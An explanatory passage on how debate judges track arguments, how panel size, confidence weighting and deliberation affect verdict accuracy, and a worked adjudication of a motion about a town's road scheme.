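WSDC expects judges to track arguments and responses, and to be able to summarise the debate fairly before they evaluate it. Judges usually take notes in a table with a row for each argument and a column for each speech, and they write an opponent's answer in the same row as the argument. At the end they can see which arguments nobody answered, and a story that a speaker repeats still takes up only one row.

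A judge shouldn't treat every unanswered point as won. WUDC gives the example of a speaker in a debate on legalising drugs who says that pink elephants are cute. Opponents can safely ignore this because it gives no reason to legalise drugs. They can also ignore a sad story that doesn't bear on the motion.

WUDC's compilers wrote their manual partly because they thought that judging without shared standards was "more inconsistent and random". They gave no figures on how often judges disagreed, but a tournament could measure this by having two panels watch the same recordings. Suppose the panels choose the same winner in 29 of 50 four-team debates, or 58%. Panels that picked winners at random would agree 25% of the time, so the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most they could achieve, is

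(58 − 25) ÷ (100 − 25) = 0.44.

If agreement between panels rises after judges start using a rubric, the rubric has made them more consistent, but it may not have made them more accurate. Two panels that both admire confident speakers will agree closely. The tournament would also need a fixed-evidence test to find out whether style is swaying both panels.

### How panels help, and when they don't

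Adding judges should cancel out errors that differ from person to person. Under the World Schools rules (WSDC, 2021), three judges decide independently and have one vote each. If each judge has a 65% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 72% of the time, and a majority of nine would be right about 83% of the time.

Adding judges makes a majority verdict less accurate when most judges make the same mistake. In the detective debates, about 43% of judges correctly chose the culprit when the debater on the false side used the styling. If every judge had a 43% chance of being right, a panel of three would be right about 40% of the time and a panel of nine only 33%. When judges all respond to the same technique, their agreement also makes a wrong verdict look more trustworthy.

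Shared information has a similar effect. Suppose that in one debate in five, a convincing falsehood leads every judge to the wrong verdict. Then no panel, however large, can be right more than 80% of the time.

Confidence-weighted voting gives more confident judges more influence. Suppose two judges favour the owner with 55% and 60% confidence, and a third favours the insurer with 95%. The owner wins a simple vote two to one. If votes are weighted by how far each judge's confidence exceeds 50%, the insurer wins with 45 points to the owner's 15 (5 + 10).

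Giving more weight to a confident judge's vote makes sense if he noticed something decisive, but not if he was merely impressed. In Carro and colleagues' analysis, weighting led two more groups out of 72 to the correct answer, but Liu and colleagues' most confident judges were right less than half the time. A panel should therefore weight votes only if it has checked, on earlier questions with known answers, that its confident judges are right more often. Most tournaments can't do this because their motions have no known answers.

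Competitions can also remove extreme scores. The Pretoria moot court drops each speaker's highest and lowest scores when at least four judges sit. This limits the influence of a single judge who was swayed by a performance, but it can also discard the score of the only judge who noticed a false citation, since that score is likely to be the lowest.

WUDC panels have 15 minutes to deliberate and rank four teams. The chair first asks the other judges for their provisional rankings, then directs discussion to where they differ. A judge in the minority should defend his view, and the others shouldn't assume that he is wrong. If the panel hasn't agreed after about 12 minutes, it votes on the rankings still in dispute, and the chair breaks ties.

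Such votes don't always produce a ranking. Suppose one judge prefers A to B to C, another prefers B to C to A, and the third prefers C to A to B. A majority places A above B, B above C, and C above A, so the panel has to go back to the arguments.

Deliberation works best when judges know different things. A judge who noted a fact that the others missed can correct them, but if nobody noted it, more discussion will only make them surer of the story they already share. Juries mostly end up with the verdict that the majority favoured at the start, so it would help to have each judge write down a ranking and the main reason for it before anyone speaks. Otherwise, judges who speak later will have already heard other opinions, so their own won't be independent.

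### One adjudication from start to finish

Suppose a town has closed several streets to through traffic, and the motion is "This House believes that the road scheme has made the town safer." The defenders say that road injuries fell from 120 in the year before the scheme to 90 in the year after, and that in a similar town without a scheme they fell from 110 to 100. The opponents describe an ambulance that took four extra minutes to reach a man with chest pains because a row of new planters was in its way. They also say the scheme "strangles" the town.

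The judge puts aside his own opinion of road schemes, as WSDC expects, and copies out the motion. It concerns safety in the town, so it covers both road injuries and ambulances, but not trade or convenience. He then lists the claims:

| Claim | Support offered | What the judge can accept |
|---|---|---|
| Road injuries fell by 30 | Yearly counts, which nobody disputes | All of it |
| The scheme caused the fall | A smaller fall in a similar town | Probably true of part of the fall |
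| The scheme delayed an ambulance | One detailed account, which nobody disputes | This happened once |
| Ambulances are often late because of the scheme | The same account | Possible, but unproved |
| The scheme "strangles" the town | The same account | See the restatement below |

The judge restates the "strangling" metaphor in literal words of similar strength: "The scheme severely restricts movement into and around the town, and this will do grave and increasing harm." The metaphor also suggests that the town can't survive unless the scheme is removed entirely. The opponents have shown that one ambulance had trouble on one journey, but they have given no traffic figures and no sign that the problem is growing. The word "strangling" therefore adds nothing to their case beyond the evidence about the ambulance.

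Next he compares the two falls. Injuries dropped by 25% in the town with the scheme and by about 9% in the other. If the first town had followed the second, it would have had

120 × (100 ÷ 110) ≈ 109 injuries.

It had 90, so the scheme may have prevented about 19. The defenders can't credit the scheme with all 30, because about 11 would probably have disappeared anyway.

Even the 19 are uncertain, since injuries vary by chance. Relative to the other town, injuries were 17.5% lower than expected. If accidents happen independently, the 95% range runs from about 44% lower to 21% higher. The scheme probably reduced injuries, but one year's figures from two towns can't rule out that it had no effect. The council may also have acted because 120 was unusually high, in which case injuries would probably have fallen somewhat without the scheme.

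A tournament judge shouldn't raise these doubts for the opponents, who could have done so themselves, but the judge of an AI debate should. He might first put the probability that the scheme reduced injuries at a little over 80%, ignoring the bad-year problem and anything else he knows, and then lower it to allow for that problem.

He now considers what the ambulance story proves. It shows that the planters can delay an ambulance, which he couldn't have learned from the injury figures. It doesn't show how often this happens, or whether ambulances now save time on other streets because there is less traffic. The missing evidence is the average response time before and after the scheme. A four-minute delay could kill someone, and many of the 19 prevented injuries may have been minor, so a few more cases like this could outweigh them. But the opponents described only one case and didn't say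 that the man suffered lasting harm.

At a tournament, his written reasons might read:

> The defenders win narrowly. Injuries fell faster here than in a similar town, which suggests that the scheme prevented about 19 injuries in a year. The opponents proved that it delayed one ambulance, which I took seriously as a danger. They did not show that such delays are common or that anyone came to lasting harm. I gave no separate weight to the word "strangles". Figures showing that ambulances were generally slower could have changed my decision.

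Before handing in his decision, the judge can imagine the styles reversed, with the defenders telling of a child whom the closed street saved from a speeding van, and the opponents offering a dry sentence about one delayed emergency vehicle. If he would then have found the debate much less close, the ambulance story probably influenced him more than it should have as evidence.

### How the motion changes the verdict

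The same speeches would produce different results under other motions:

| Motion | Likely winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The scheme has reduced road injuries | Defenders | The ambulance delay is not a road injury |
| The scheme has made the town safer | Defenders, narrowly | A probable benefit against one proven delay |
| The scheme has never delayed an ambulance | Opponents | One confirmed case is enough |
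| The council should remove the scheme | Defenders | Moving the planters might solve the problem |
| Every town should adopt such a scheme | Opponents | One town's results say little about the rest |

The fourth verdict assumes that the defenders mention moving the planters. If they don't, a tournament judge can't suggest it for them, though he can still notice that the opponents never explained why the whole scheme must be scrapped.

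The rules can affect how much evidence it takes to disprove a claim that something never happens. A judges' briefing from the National Speech & Debate Association on World Schools debating requires the side opposing an absolute motion to show that it is false in a significant minority of cases. A single confirmed delay would disprove the motion "Road schemes never delay ambulances" as a statement of fact, but under the briefing's standard the opponents would need evidence from a fair number of schemes. A judge who hasn't settled which standard applies before the first speech may choose the one that suits the story he liked.
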